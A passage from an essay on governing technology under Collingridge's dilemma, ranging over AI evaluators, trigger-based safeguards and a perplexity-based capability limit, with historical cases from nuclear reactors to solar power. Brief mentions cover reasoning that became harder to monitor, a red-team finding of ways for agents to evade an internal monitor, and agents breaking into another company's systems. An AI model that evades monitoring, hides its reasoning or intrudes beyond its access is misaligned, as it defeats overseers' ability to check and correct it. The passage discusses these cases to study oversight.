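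The reply assumes that people can tell beforehand which steps are survivable. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes three cases in which experts disagreed about this: early research that combined DNA from different organisms, later experiments that made dangerous flu viruses more transmissible, and new particle colliders that a few scientists feared could destroy the Earth. Both kinds of biological research paused while experts assessed the risk. The early DNA work and the colliders went ahead without disaster, but the article says this may have been luck rather than good judgement.

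Those pauses were also easier to arrange than a pause in AI would be. The researchers belonged to small, close-knit communities, and many depended on public funding, whereas AI developers are competing private companies. Minor failures may not provide a warning either, since a model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to misbehave successfully would produce few of them.

### Could the criteria stop new technology?

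*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* argues that people might stop developing new technologies altogether if they took Collingridge's criteria seriously. Nobody knows the control cost of a truly new technology, whereas the faults of existing ones are already known. A strict regulator could reject almost any AI system on these grounds, including one that reasons entirely in readable text.

The criteria are more reasonable for comparing options than as a test that each technology must pass. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge described several "equivalent" ways to make technology easier to control, which suggests that a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. He also wanted people to keep examining entrenched technologies, so he did not treat the status quo as safe by default. A country that rejects a new energy source is choosing to keep the old one, which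 may be the bigger mistake.

This reply leaves open how much weight to give each criterion. If latent reasoning halved the cost of a capable model but doubled the time needed to find its mistakes, Collingridge's method wouldn't settle whether to adopt it. Under these criteria, the choice is clearest when two designs are about equally useful and one is easier to correct.

### Problems that need large changes

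Genus and Stirling also point out that some problems, such as climate change, seem to need urgent change on a scale that small steps may not achieve. They argue that small steps can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains. The same worry applies to AI safety. Fourteen months after Korbak and colleagues made their cautious requests, a leading model had become much harder to monitor.

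A stronger reply is that the size of a step doesn't determine how easily people can reverse it. A temporary halt to training the most capable models would be a large change, but developers could lift it if the danger proved imaginary. They would lose time and perhaps customers, but they would keep their models and knowledge. A small change can be harder to undo, as when a company publishes the weights of one more model. Collingridge's preference for small steps would count against the halt, but his more basic preference for correctable decisions could support it.

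Small steps also help only if people learn the result of each step before taking the next. Asbestos workers often developed lung cancer decades after they were first exposed. AI developers release new models every few months, while effects such as dependence on companion apps may take years to appear. By the time researchers measure one model's effects, its developer may have built several more on the same design.

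## What can constructive and anticipatory technology assessment do?

Collingridge wanted more people to have a say in technology but never explained how they could get one. Technology assessors have since developed practical methods, including holding workshops, setting up review panels and placing social scientists in laboratories. These methods can reveal problems early and sometimes change a project, but they rarely allow anyone to stop a developer who wants to go ahead. The best-known experiment to be called off, a British geoengineering test, depended on public money. In 2026 AI companies adopted some similar practices, mostly on terms they set themselves.

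### Why early assessment ran into the dilemma

Technology assessment began as advice to governments and large organisations. *Traditional and modern Technology Assessment* (van den Ende, Mulder and colleagues, 1998) traces it to the 1950s, when American think tanks such as RAND forecast technical trends to help companies and agencies plan their investments. As people became more worried about side effects, assessors began to forecast those too, and in 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose. Its staff often set out several policies, each suited to different political values, and left the choice to politicians. Congress abolished the office after the Republicans won the 1994 elections and cut the congressional budget for advisers.

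Predicting a technology's effects early required knowledge that Collingridge thought people lacked. One forecaster predicted that glass fibre would replace synthetic fibres in tyres, and it never caught on. Companies introduced the telephone for business, but customers wanted it for chatting. The oil crisis of 1973 made many assessments worthless, including some that few people had thought were about energy. Assessors could wait for better evidence, but then they would be advising on a finished design. In *Negotiating Plausibility*, Selin (2014) rejects both approaches because predictions fail and waiting allows a technology to shut out better ones.

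The American office also listened to a narrow range of people. According to *Reinventing Technology Assessment* in Issues in Science and Technology, it never learned to gather the informed views of ordinary citizens. European assessors tried harder. In 1993 a Dutch panel of 15 lay people spent three days questioning experts about genetically modified animals and then published its conclusions. But the panel still advised politicians, and the scientists designing the animals could ignore it.

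### Constructive technology assessment

Constructive technology assessment brings users, critics and other affected groups into the design of a technology while it is being developed. It came out of a 1984 Dutch government memorandum and the assessment office that the government set up two years later, now the Rathenau Institute. According to Schot's encyclopedia article *Constructive Technology Assessment*, the founders of this approach wanted to change the two-track way modern societies handle technology, in which engineers in laboratories invent without having to think about the effects and regulators later limit the damage, for example by requiring filters on chimneys.

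The separation matters because designers build their assumptions about users into a product. In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) gives the example of car makers who ask drivers trying a new model about comfort, speed and acceleration. The drivers appear to want more of all three because nobody has asked whether they would like a different way to travel. AI companies do something similar when they ask users which of two answers they prefer. Users cannot reply that they would accept a slower answer if an investigator could check the reasoning behind it.

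Schot and Rip (1997), in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, identified three general strategies. Technology forcing means setting a requirement that existing products can't meet, so developers have to invent one that can. In 1990, California required 2 per cent of the cars large makers sold there in 1998 to produce no exhaust emissions, but it dropped that deadline after the makers objected. A regulator could likewise require a minimum level of monitorability from AI models and leave developers to work out how to reach it. The regulator would need a reliable test and enough resolve to keep the requirement when companies said it was impossible to meet.

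Strategic niche management means protecting a young technology from full competition while people learn how to make and use it. The protection might be a subsidy or a trial in one town. Schot and Geels describe such niches as places where a technology, its users' habits and the rules about it can develop together. Without this protection, many promising inventions fail between the laboratory and the market. For AI, a government could buy systems whose reasoning people can read for its own offices, even if they were somewhat weaker than the alternatives. Unlike a research grant alone, these purchases would produce experience with using the systems as well as income for their developers.

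Schot and Rip's remaining strategy is to create "loci for alignment", places where developers regularly meet the people their work will affect. The Dutch assessment office tried this in PRISMA, a project that encouraged companies to prevent waste. According to Schot, some companies began to consider the environment when designing products, and ministries moved their support from cleaning up pollution to preventing it. But the companies preferred small, easy improvements and never discussed more radical designs with environmental groups.

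### How a scenario workshop works

In 2008 Arie Rip and Haico te Kulve published three scenarios about food packaging that uses nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Researchers were developing plastics that kept air out better, silver particles that killed bacteria, and sensors that detected spoiled food. *Constructing Productive Engagement* (te Kulve and Rip, 2011) explains how to prepare a workshop around such scenarios.

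The organisers begin by studying the industry, reading reports and interviewing people to find out who depends on whom. In food packaging they found a "waiting game", in which companies would not invest much until regulators clarified the rules, and regulators were waiting to see what companies would sell. The large retail chains could in effect decide which packaging reached the shops.

The organisers use that study to decide whom to invite. They look for people who could change the outcome, so the list for food packaging included materials suppliers, food brands, researchers, regulators, campaign groups and, above all, retailers. A random sample of shoppers would have been more representative but could not have ended the waiting game.

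The organisers then write several stories that start from the present and differ in who makes the first move:

- In "Little Nano", nobody does. Researchers turn to work that will pay off sooner, and the grand promises fade.
- In "Regulation Helps", politicians and campaigners push regulators to act. Consumers and retailers gain confidence, and large companies proceed cautiously, but small ones struggle with the cost of compliance.
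- In "Thresholds Are Passed", researchers and industrialists form a joint platform and persuade some critical campaign groups to join by offering them influence over the technology. Government support follows, and then pharmaceutical companies arrive and make production cheaper.

At the workshop, the participants correct the stories until they recognise themselves in them. A retailer can hear how a regulator would react to a new product before anyone has made it, and both can try out an agreement without being bound by it. The organisers are supposed to disclose their aims, because whoever writes the stories influences the discussion. In a 2008 doctoral thesis, van Merkerk added a stage in which each participant works through a scenario alone before the group meets.

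Te Kulve used detailed versions of the three stories in a workshop in early 2009. He and Rip, who organised such workshops, say evaluations found that participants thought somewhat more broadly and made some use of new insights. The Dutch programme behind this work held almost twenty workshops. Some were less successful because the participants had little at stake.

A workshop on latent reasoning would start from a different impasse, in which AI companies keep building more capable models and each waits for the others before holding anything back. One scenario might therefore begin with an insurer that refuses to cover AI agents whose reasoning investigators can't read. Insurers have had this sort of influence before. A 2004 report by the reinsurer Swiss Re on the risks of nanoparticles helped turn a disputed worry into one that companies had to take seriously.

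### Who takes part, and who decides

Inviting the people with the most influence leaves out nearly everyone else. Audley Genus and Anne-Marie Coles made this criticism in *On Constructive Technology Assessment and Limitations on Public Participation in Technology Assessment* (2005). They thought the method's advocates had paid too little attention to who takes part and on what terms. Schot concedes that democracy was never a prominent goal, though he expects wider participation to make design more democratic anyway. Other defenders reply that a public meeting can be pointless if the people attending have no influence over developers.

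Schot's Dutch cases give some support to both sides. In one, representatives of companies, supermarkets, universities, ministries, consumers and environmental groups met three times to discuss protein foods that might replace meat. The meetings revealed that the developers had neglected taste and texture, and several companies and universities started new research programmes. But the participants never discussed what people value in food, and the consultation did not continue once the research began.

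The debate over Rotterdam's harbour involved many more people but had less effect on the main decision. In 1996 the Dutch cabinet set aside a year for the public to debate whether the harbour needed to expand. People contributed through meetings, interviews and questionnaires, and suggested ferries and underground pipelines for freight. The organisers concluded that the harbour would be about 1,000 hectares short of space by 2018. Environmental groups disagreed, arguing that companies could clean up and reuse polluted land. The government decided to build, but it also ordered studies and measures that Schot believes would not have happened without the debate. In a survey, 71 per cent of participants said citizens had little influence on the result. Many senior officials and industry representatives had held back their comments until the public discussion was over.

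Bringing technology developers and civil society groups together is not enough either. *Creating Inquiry Between Technology Developers and Civil Society Actors* describes an event at the European Parliament where campaign groups and trade unions presented their concerns about nanotechnology at work. Scientists and industry representatives attended but said little in response, and participants generally treated a concern as shared only when a moderator told them it was.

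te Kulve and Rip answer that powerful people dominate discussions whatever the format, and that a good scenario at least shows everyone who depends on whom. But a campaigner who understands a company's power better still can't make the company do anything. Companies can also stay away. The chemical company DuPont worked with an environmental group on a framework for the risks of nanomaterials, whereas Monsanto refused to discuss its genetically modified products with such groups. A voluntary method has least effect on the companies that most need it.

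### Real-time assessment and anticipatory governance

The American researchers Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, proposed a four-part programme to make assessment part of research from the beginning. Social scientists would study how society handled similar technologies in the past, map who was researching what, and follow public and media responses to give early warning of trouble. They would also assess likely effects and discuss the choices with the scientists while the work was under way.

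The historical part has developed furthest at the University of Michigan. In April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT, the Michigan programme published *What's in the Chatterbox?*, a study of large language models. It used the history of earlier technologies to anticipate effects such as the environmental burden of data centres and changes in professional work. History was a good guide to these effects because they depend on institutions that change slowly. No one could have predicted from it that models would reason in readable text, or that the text would become less informative.

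Anticipatory governance, which David Guston and colleagues developed at Arizona State University, means building the capacity to explore possible futures and respond to them while a technology can still be managed. It combines foresight, which considers several plausible futures without committing to one, with public engagement and with integration, in which social scientists work alongside natural scientists. Ireland's National Economic and Social Council recommends it for AI. The council's *Artificial Intelligence in Service of Society* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act needs scenario planning and continuous monitoring alongside it so that governments do not get locked into a technology or a policy.

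The council's report shows how quickly foresight about AI can become outdated. In April 2026, it described AI agents as still failing often and depending on human supervision. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An advocate of anticipatory governance would reply that this is why monitoring has to be continuous, but a council that publishes a report every year or two can't do that alone.

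The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to this kind of foresight for another reason. In *If and Then* (2007), he argued that writers on the ethics of nanotechnology start with a possibility and soon treat it as a fact. For example, a writer might say that people would need new protections if brain implants could one day read thoughts, then a few pages later demand action as if such implants were on their way. In his view, this diverts attention from real problems to imaginary ones. Nordmann has since questioned whether responsible innovation needs any knowledge of the future.

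People who use scenarios have a partial answer. *Assessing the Sociocultural Impacts of Emerging Molecular Technologies for the Early Diagnosis* calls scenarios "controlled speculation" because their writers study history and ask how the people involved would respond. Rip shares some of Nordmann's concern, and in 2009 they jointly criticised ethical debates that had lost touch with the choices researchers were making. A scenario can also be useful without being accurate, since people may act on its warning and prevent the outcome it describes.

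Nordmann's objection applies to part of the argument over Astra. Some commentators jumped from a report of looped layers to the conclusion that the model did nearly all its thinking out of sight. The objection applies much less to the fall in monitorability, which OpenAI had measured. Safety researchers can answer it by stating which steps in an argument have been observed and which are still guesses.

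### Social scientists in the laboratory

The integration part of anticipatory governance has come closest to an experiment. From 2009, Erik Fisher of Arizona State University coordinated Socio-Technical Integration Research, a project that planned to place young social scientists and humanities scholars in some twenty laboratories. Visitors typically stayed about twelve weeks. Whenever a researcher faced a decision, the visitor asked what had prompted it, what the researcher was taking into account, what else could be done and what might follow.

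Fisher and other participants reported that these conversations led researchers to notice alternatives and sometimes to change their experiments or safety practices. They published mostly case studies, usually written by the people who had made the visits. There is little measured evidence for comparing laboratories or estimating how many of the changes would have happened anyway. Most of the changes were small. A doctoral student can choose a safer material for an experiment, but the head of the laboratory and its funders decide whether to pursue that line of research.

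Scientists may also welcome the visitors out of self-interest. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021) summarises a study in which Kokotovich and colleagues interviewed 20 American researchers who worked on nanotechnology in food and farming. The researchers saw responsible innovation as a way to improve people's lives, but also to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Self-interest can still lead to safer work, but it becomes a problem when a company can protect its reputation more cheaply by publicising the visit than by acting on the visitor's findings.

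### Responsible innovation and the SPICE balloon

In *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten combined many of these ideas. They asked researchers and funders to anticipate effects, examine their own motives and assumptions, include a wider range of people, and change course in response to what they learn. Their main case study was the Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) project.

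SPICE began in 2010 with money from Britain's research councils. Its scientists studied whether people could cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. For a field test, engineers planned to fly a balloon one kilometre up on a tether and pump water to it through a hose, to learn how to build a system that would reach about twenty kilometres. The water would have had no effect on the climate.

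The research councils made the test pass through a stage gate, a point at which a project stops until reviewers decide whether it may continue. As Fondazione Bassetti (2013) explains, an independent panel judged the team's answers to a set of criteria and advised the councils whether to allow the test and on what conditions. The team had to show that it had:

- identified the risks of the test and made them acceptable;
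- complied with the relevant regulations;
- explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly;
- described possible uses and effects, and arranged to keep reviewing them;
- found ways to learn what the public and other interested groups thought.

When the panel met in June 2011, it was satisfied on risk and regulation but wanted more work on the other three criteria. That autumn more than fifty campaign groups called for the test to be cancelled, and the councils postponed it. The team cancelled it in May 2012. Matthew Watson, who led the project, cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application for similar technology by two people connected with SPICE. Many of the others involved in SPICE had not known about the application, and it raised the question of who might profit. The laboratory and computer studies continued.

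It's hard to tell how much the framework contributed to this outcome. University of Exeter's *Responsible innovation* says it led the team to drop the test in favour of wider public discussion. But Owen was a professor at Exeter, and the page was written to show the impact of his work. Macnaghten had chaired the panel, so he and his co-authors were reporting on a process they had helped to run. The campaign and the patent might have ended the test without the framework. The stage gate did at least delay the test until the patent and the missing rules became public issues.

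An ordinary risk assessment would have approved the SPICE balloon test because the test itself was harmless. People objected to what it might lead to. Similarly, modest looping in an AI model worries people mainly because a company could go on to loop the model much more. A panel like the one for SPICE could ask about that next step. A sceptic would say that this lets an imagined future block harmless research, and engineers did learn less because the test was cancelled. But the panel had asked only for more work before the test and had not recommended cancelling it.

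SPICE was also easy to stop because the research councils were paying for it, the team was small, and no competitor was about to fly a similar balloon. Without a funder behind it, the panel could only have used persuasion. Genus and Stirling argue that writers on responsible innovation tend to neglect power and accountability, and that people often make the key commitments before the public is consulted.

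### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outsiders in a way that resembles the laboratory placements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These organisations publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

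An earlier visit suggests what evaluators can achieve with this kind of access. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as Astra. The company might have made the change anyway, but this is a larger and more definite result than most reported from university laboratories.

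Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Bank examiners work for an authority that can fine a bank or restrict its business, while METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. They have some power because they can embarrass the company by publishing a report. They would have more if a law required companies to admit evaluators, because a company that disliked a report could not end the arrangement.

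The evaluators are also a narrow group by the standards of constructive assessment. Most are technical specialists who look for flaws in a model or its safeguards. Nobody in these arrangements represents the office workers who will use the agents or the people the agents will make decisions about. Specialists are probably the right choice for detecting hidden misbehaviour, since few members of the public could do the work. They are less suited to deciding how much performance to give up for readable reasoning, because that is partly a question of values.

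OpenAI has introduced something like a stage gate as well. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. Developers must supply a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for the next stage. The first review comes early enough to stop a design before customers depend on it. But the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it passes, whereas the SPICE team had to satisfy its funders.

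### Safeguards tied to a trigger

A company can also decide in advance what it will do if a test shows a certain result. Such a commitment needs a measurement, a threshold and an action. It appeals to people facing Collingridge's dilemma because they can agree on the action while the danger is hypothetical and nobody has to give anything up yet.

The threshold has to leave time to act. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of D, that scores rise by g points a month, that a safeguard takes L months to build, and that the test may understate the true score by e points. The company should then start work at a score no higher than

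T = D − gL − e.

If D is 80, g is 5, L is 4 and e is 10, work has to begin at a score of 50. This assumes that scores rise steadily, and they may not. Astra, for instance, scored nearly four times as high as its predecessor for control over its reasoning, so a threshold between their two scores would have given OpenAI no warning before Astra existed.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contains commitments of this type. In May 2025 the company applied stricter protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons such as biological ones. It did so without waiting for conclusive evidence that the model was that dangerous.

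OpenAI had promised only to report the scores for its early warning about control. A stronger commitment would have specified how OpenAI would respond to a high score, such as by returning to an earlier version of the model or limiting its use.

Companies can also change their own commitments. In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules. Revision makes sense when a company has learned that its old rules were poor, and Collingridge would have wanted rules that people could correct. But a company is most tempted to revise a threshold when a valuable model is about to cross it. Requiring an outside body's approval for changes would reduce that temptation while still allowing the rules to be corrected.

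### The dispute over capability limits

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would act as triggers, requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, and would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, than give up human control. Such an agreement could slow development, but its purpose is to make progress depend on safety.

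They suggested perplexity, the measure of text prediction, as the yardstick, an idea that came from Pachocki. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a passage, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a passage has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. Their product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is attractive because developers already use it and can calculate it without human judges during pre-training, well before a model becomes a product.

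Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Two models can predict text equally well even if one has had far more training in using tools or carrying out long tasks. He also thought the measure would be easy to game. For instance, a company near the limit could make its model worse at predicting the test passages without making it less capable at work.

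Kaplan also objected that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. Korbak and colleagues had listed heavy reinforcement learning as a threat to readable reasoning, so the limit could harm it. But the limit could also help, because models that predict text better tend to be better at unwritten reasoning. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

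Perplexity is also an awkward way to measure how far AI exceeds people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time predicted text better than people. By this measure AI passed human ability years ago, when it was far weaker than people at most work. The laboratories would have to link perplexity to other tests to set their limits, and the link would shift whenever training methods changed. A set of tests would be harder to game, but also harder to agree on.

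Kaplan and Altman work for competitors, and each company has an interest in a yardstick that suits its own models. Still, industries have coordinated on technology before. Te Kulve and Rip point to the semiconductor industry, whose companies regularly prepared a joint roadmap of the advances they expected. Each company gained by following it, because suppliers and customers were planning for the same advances. But under a capability limit, each laboratory would have to forgo capabilities that its rivals might secretly develop, so the laboratories would need inspectors they all trusted as well as a yardstick.

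## What do earlier attempts to steer a technology show?

People have steered technologies more successfully when they controlled the money or the laboratories than when a profitable product was already on sale. The US Navy's money helped light-water reactors beat their rivals before anyone had properly compared the designs. American regulators began removing lead from petrol half a century after doctors first objected to it. Biologists restricted research on recombinant DNA early and relaxed the rules when their fears faded. Governments supported solar power for decades before it could compete.

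### Light-water reactors

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to cool its core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In the early 1950s it was one of several promising designs, and nobody knew which would make the cheapest or safest power station. British engineers were cooling reactors with gas, Canadians were working with heavy water, and American laboratories were also experimenting with liquid sodium.

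The American navy made the first major choice of reactor design, for use in submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran its reactor programme, wanted something compact and reliable, and the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, used pressurised water. The navy tried sodium cooling in its second, the Seawolf, but had trouble with leaks and replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in Pennsylvania in 1957, also used a reactor derived from naval work. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the later dominance of light water largely to this head start, and notes that experts considered other designs superior.

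General Electric and Westinghouse then extended the lead by selling their early commercial plants on turnkey contracts, in which the maker delivers a finished plant for a fixed price. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017), both companies lost a lot of money on these 14 plants. But utilities took the low prices as a guide to what nuclear power would cost, expected bigger plants to be cheaper still, and kept ordering without a fixed price. Orders came in so quickly that utilities had ordered most of the plants that exist today before the actual costs of building and running the first ones were available. In Arthur's model, early buyers make a technology better for later ones, but in this case later buyers also followed because they wrongly believed the technology was already cheap.

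The choice of light water has lasted. The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) table *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors* lists 417 operating reactors, of which 350 use light water and provide about 90 per cent of the capacity. In December 2025, 57 of the 62 reactors in the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* (2025) were also light-water reactors. In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave its first approval in more than 40 years for construction of a commercial reactor that does not use light water. TerraPower began building the sodium-cooled plant in Wyoming that April, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026). The plant still needs a separate licence to operate.

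It's less clear that the world ended up with the wrong reactor. Scientific American cites a review by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, which found that the alternatives now in development are "no better". Some rivals also got a fair test later. Britain built a series of advanced gas-cooled reactors, one of which took 18 years to start producing power, and then chose light water for its next station. The case is good evidence that a rich early buyer can decide which design everyone else uses, but weak evidence that another design would have been safer.

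### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, a fault in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. By then doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, though Collingridge gave it as an example of a harm that nobody could have foreseen when the car was new.

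In 1924, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at a refinery in New Jersey. Its makers suspended sales, and in 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference, where Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on industrial poisons, and others warned that the additive endangered the public. A committee then examined drivers and garage workers for a few months and found no good reason for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926. The committee had asked for further studies, but the government left most of them to the industry.

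It was still unclear whether breathing small amounts of lead over many years harmed people who never handled leaded petrol. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, observes that nearly all the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half-century began when scientists identified a new way for something to cause harm. Sometimes people already knew the material was dangerous but had thought small quantities were harmless. Leaded petrol fits this description. The companies could defend it in good faith at first, but they went on defending it less honestly for much longer.

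Midgley's team had tested an alternative, ethanol, which also prevents knocking. But refiners had to add far more ethanol than lead, and nobody could patent ordinary alcohol, so General Motors had more to gain from the lead additive.

Robert Kehoe, Collingridge's example of an expert who dominated a field, was medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive and helped pay for his research. He found lead in people who had little contact with cars, including villagers in rural Mexico. He concluded that the body could cope with a natural amount of lead, and argued that harm began only above a threshold. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes, so they were not an uncontaminated baseline. Kehoe also insisted that critics prove actual harm, while his laboratory did much of the research that might have found it.

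The most damaging challenge to leaded petrol came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had learned to measure tiny traces of lead while working out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount in their bodies. Regulators had a second reason to act in the 1970s, because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit to reduce other kinds of pollution. The United States required filling stations to offer unleaded petrol and gradually lowered the limit on lead in the rest. It banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

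The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. So the decision was partly reversible. People could change the fuel and stop most of the exposure, but they could not repair the damage to children who had already grown up with it. Kehoe's authority made it easier for everyone else to wait, but nobody can say how many years he alone added to the delay, because oil companies also had money at stake and engineers had designed engines around high-octane fuel.

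### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers around the world to hold off on the riskiest work.

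In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA research. They agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary laboratory hygiene to sealed rooms, and biological ones included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, and prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

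Laboratories could do the same genetic engineering experiments more slowly and carefully, or wait, so nobody had to invent a rival technology. This also made the restrictions easy to undo. As further studies suggested that the standard laboratory bacterium could not start an epidemic, the institutes relaxed the rules in stages from the late 1970s, and by the early 1980s they had exempted most experiments. Human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982. The restrictions delayed some laboratories and cost them money, but the technology still succeeded.

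The research was easy to restrain because it was publicly funded, the scientists were a close-knit community, and no industry yet depended on it. Parson adds that privately funded scientists tended to follow the public agencies' lead.

The same closeness narrowed the discussion. The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. Some people who lived near the laboratories also wanted a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT until a board of ordinary residents had reviewed them. The board let the work go ahead with extra safeguards.

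Asilomar may not have prevented any harm, since the experiments may have been safe all along. Parson suggests that experts knew so little that their risk assessments may have been more of a ritual than a basis for deciding. A critic could therefore argue that the restrictions were a burden with no benefit. Defenders can answer that the restrictions, like insurance, were worth having even if no harm would have occurred, and that the burden was small.

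### Solar power

Engineers at Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and for years the main customers were satellite builders, who would pay very high prices for a lightweight power source. After the oil crisis of 1973, the American and Japanese governments paid for research on solar power for use on Earth. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, and Chinese manufacturers later built very large factories. Early supporters knew that panels worked and burned no fuel, but not whether they would ever be cheap. Many of them were more worried about imported oil than about the climate.

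*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that solar panels cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. To explain the fall, the paper uses an equation that calculates cost from things engineers can measure, such as the panel's efficiency, the amount of silicon it uses and the size of the factory.

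Dividing the credit is tricky because the improvements multiplied one another. Between 1980 and 2001, efficiency rose from 8 to 13 per cent. If this had happened first, it would have lowered the cost from $29.07 to $17.89 (29.07 × 8/13), a saving of $11.18. If it had happened last, it would have lowered the cost from $6.63 to $4.08, a saving of $2.55. Kavlak and colleagues use a kind of average of the costs at the start and end, and credit efficiency with $5.96, about a quarter of the fall in those years.

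They then sorted the improvements by what had produced them. From 1980 to 2012, research and development accounted for 59 per cent of the fall, economies of scale for 22 per cent, and learning from routine production for 7 per cent. Kavlak and colleagues attribute scale, learning and private research to policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices. If companies did half of the research, the share due to these policies is

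59/2 + 22 + 7 = 58.5,

or about 60 per cent. If private research achieved nothing, it is 22 + 7 = 29 per cent, a little under a third. Publicly funded research comes on top of both figures.

The calculation's main weakness is that it assumes, without testing, that the policies caused the private activity. Some companies would have built factories and done research anyway, for satellites or remote telephone stations. Up to 23 per cent of the fall may have come from outside the solar industry, such as from chipmakers' advances in producing silicon. Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method leaves out chance meetings of people and events, without which solar panels would probably still be expensive. If so, a government that copied the policies might not get the same result.

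### Oldenziel and Habryka on steering

Solar power is also at the centre of a dispute over whether people should try to steer AI. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that anyone could make a very different, safer AI paradigm competitive enough. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, agreed and extended the point to technology in general. He argued that when a technology is harmful but gives its users a large advantage, developing a fundamentally different and slightly less competitive substitute is usually a mistake, and that it is better to reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, or restrict the technology. He thinks the idea of a substitute appeals to people partly because it sounds good, and because they overestimate their influence.

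Oldenziel accepted that substitutes sometimes succeed, but he thought market forces were usually responsible. Plastic billiard balls spared elephants because they were much cheaper than ivory ones. He considered solar power the strongest counterexample, but said that it supplied only about 2 per cent of the world's energy and that nobody had shown how much of its progress was due to policy. He thought nuclear fission and geoengineering were more promising responses to climate change.

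Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate, replied that solar and wind already supplied a large share of energy. He expected solar panels and batteries to replace much of the world's fossil fuel in the long run, and cited a figure of about 40 per cent for renewables in the European Union. Oldenziel objected that the figure was a share of electricity, which is only part of the energy people use.

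He was right about the figure. Renewables produced nearly half of the EU's electricity in 2024 but met only about a quarter of its total energy use, and much of that came from dams and wood. Worldwide, solar panels supplied about 7 per cent of electricity in 2024. Electricity is roughly a fifth of the energy that consumers use, so solar supplied about 1.4 per cent of the total (0.07 × 0.2).

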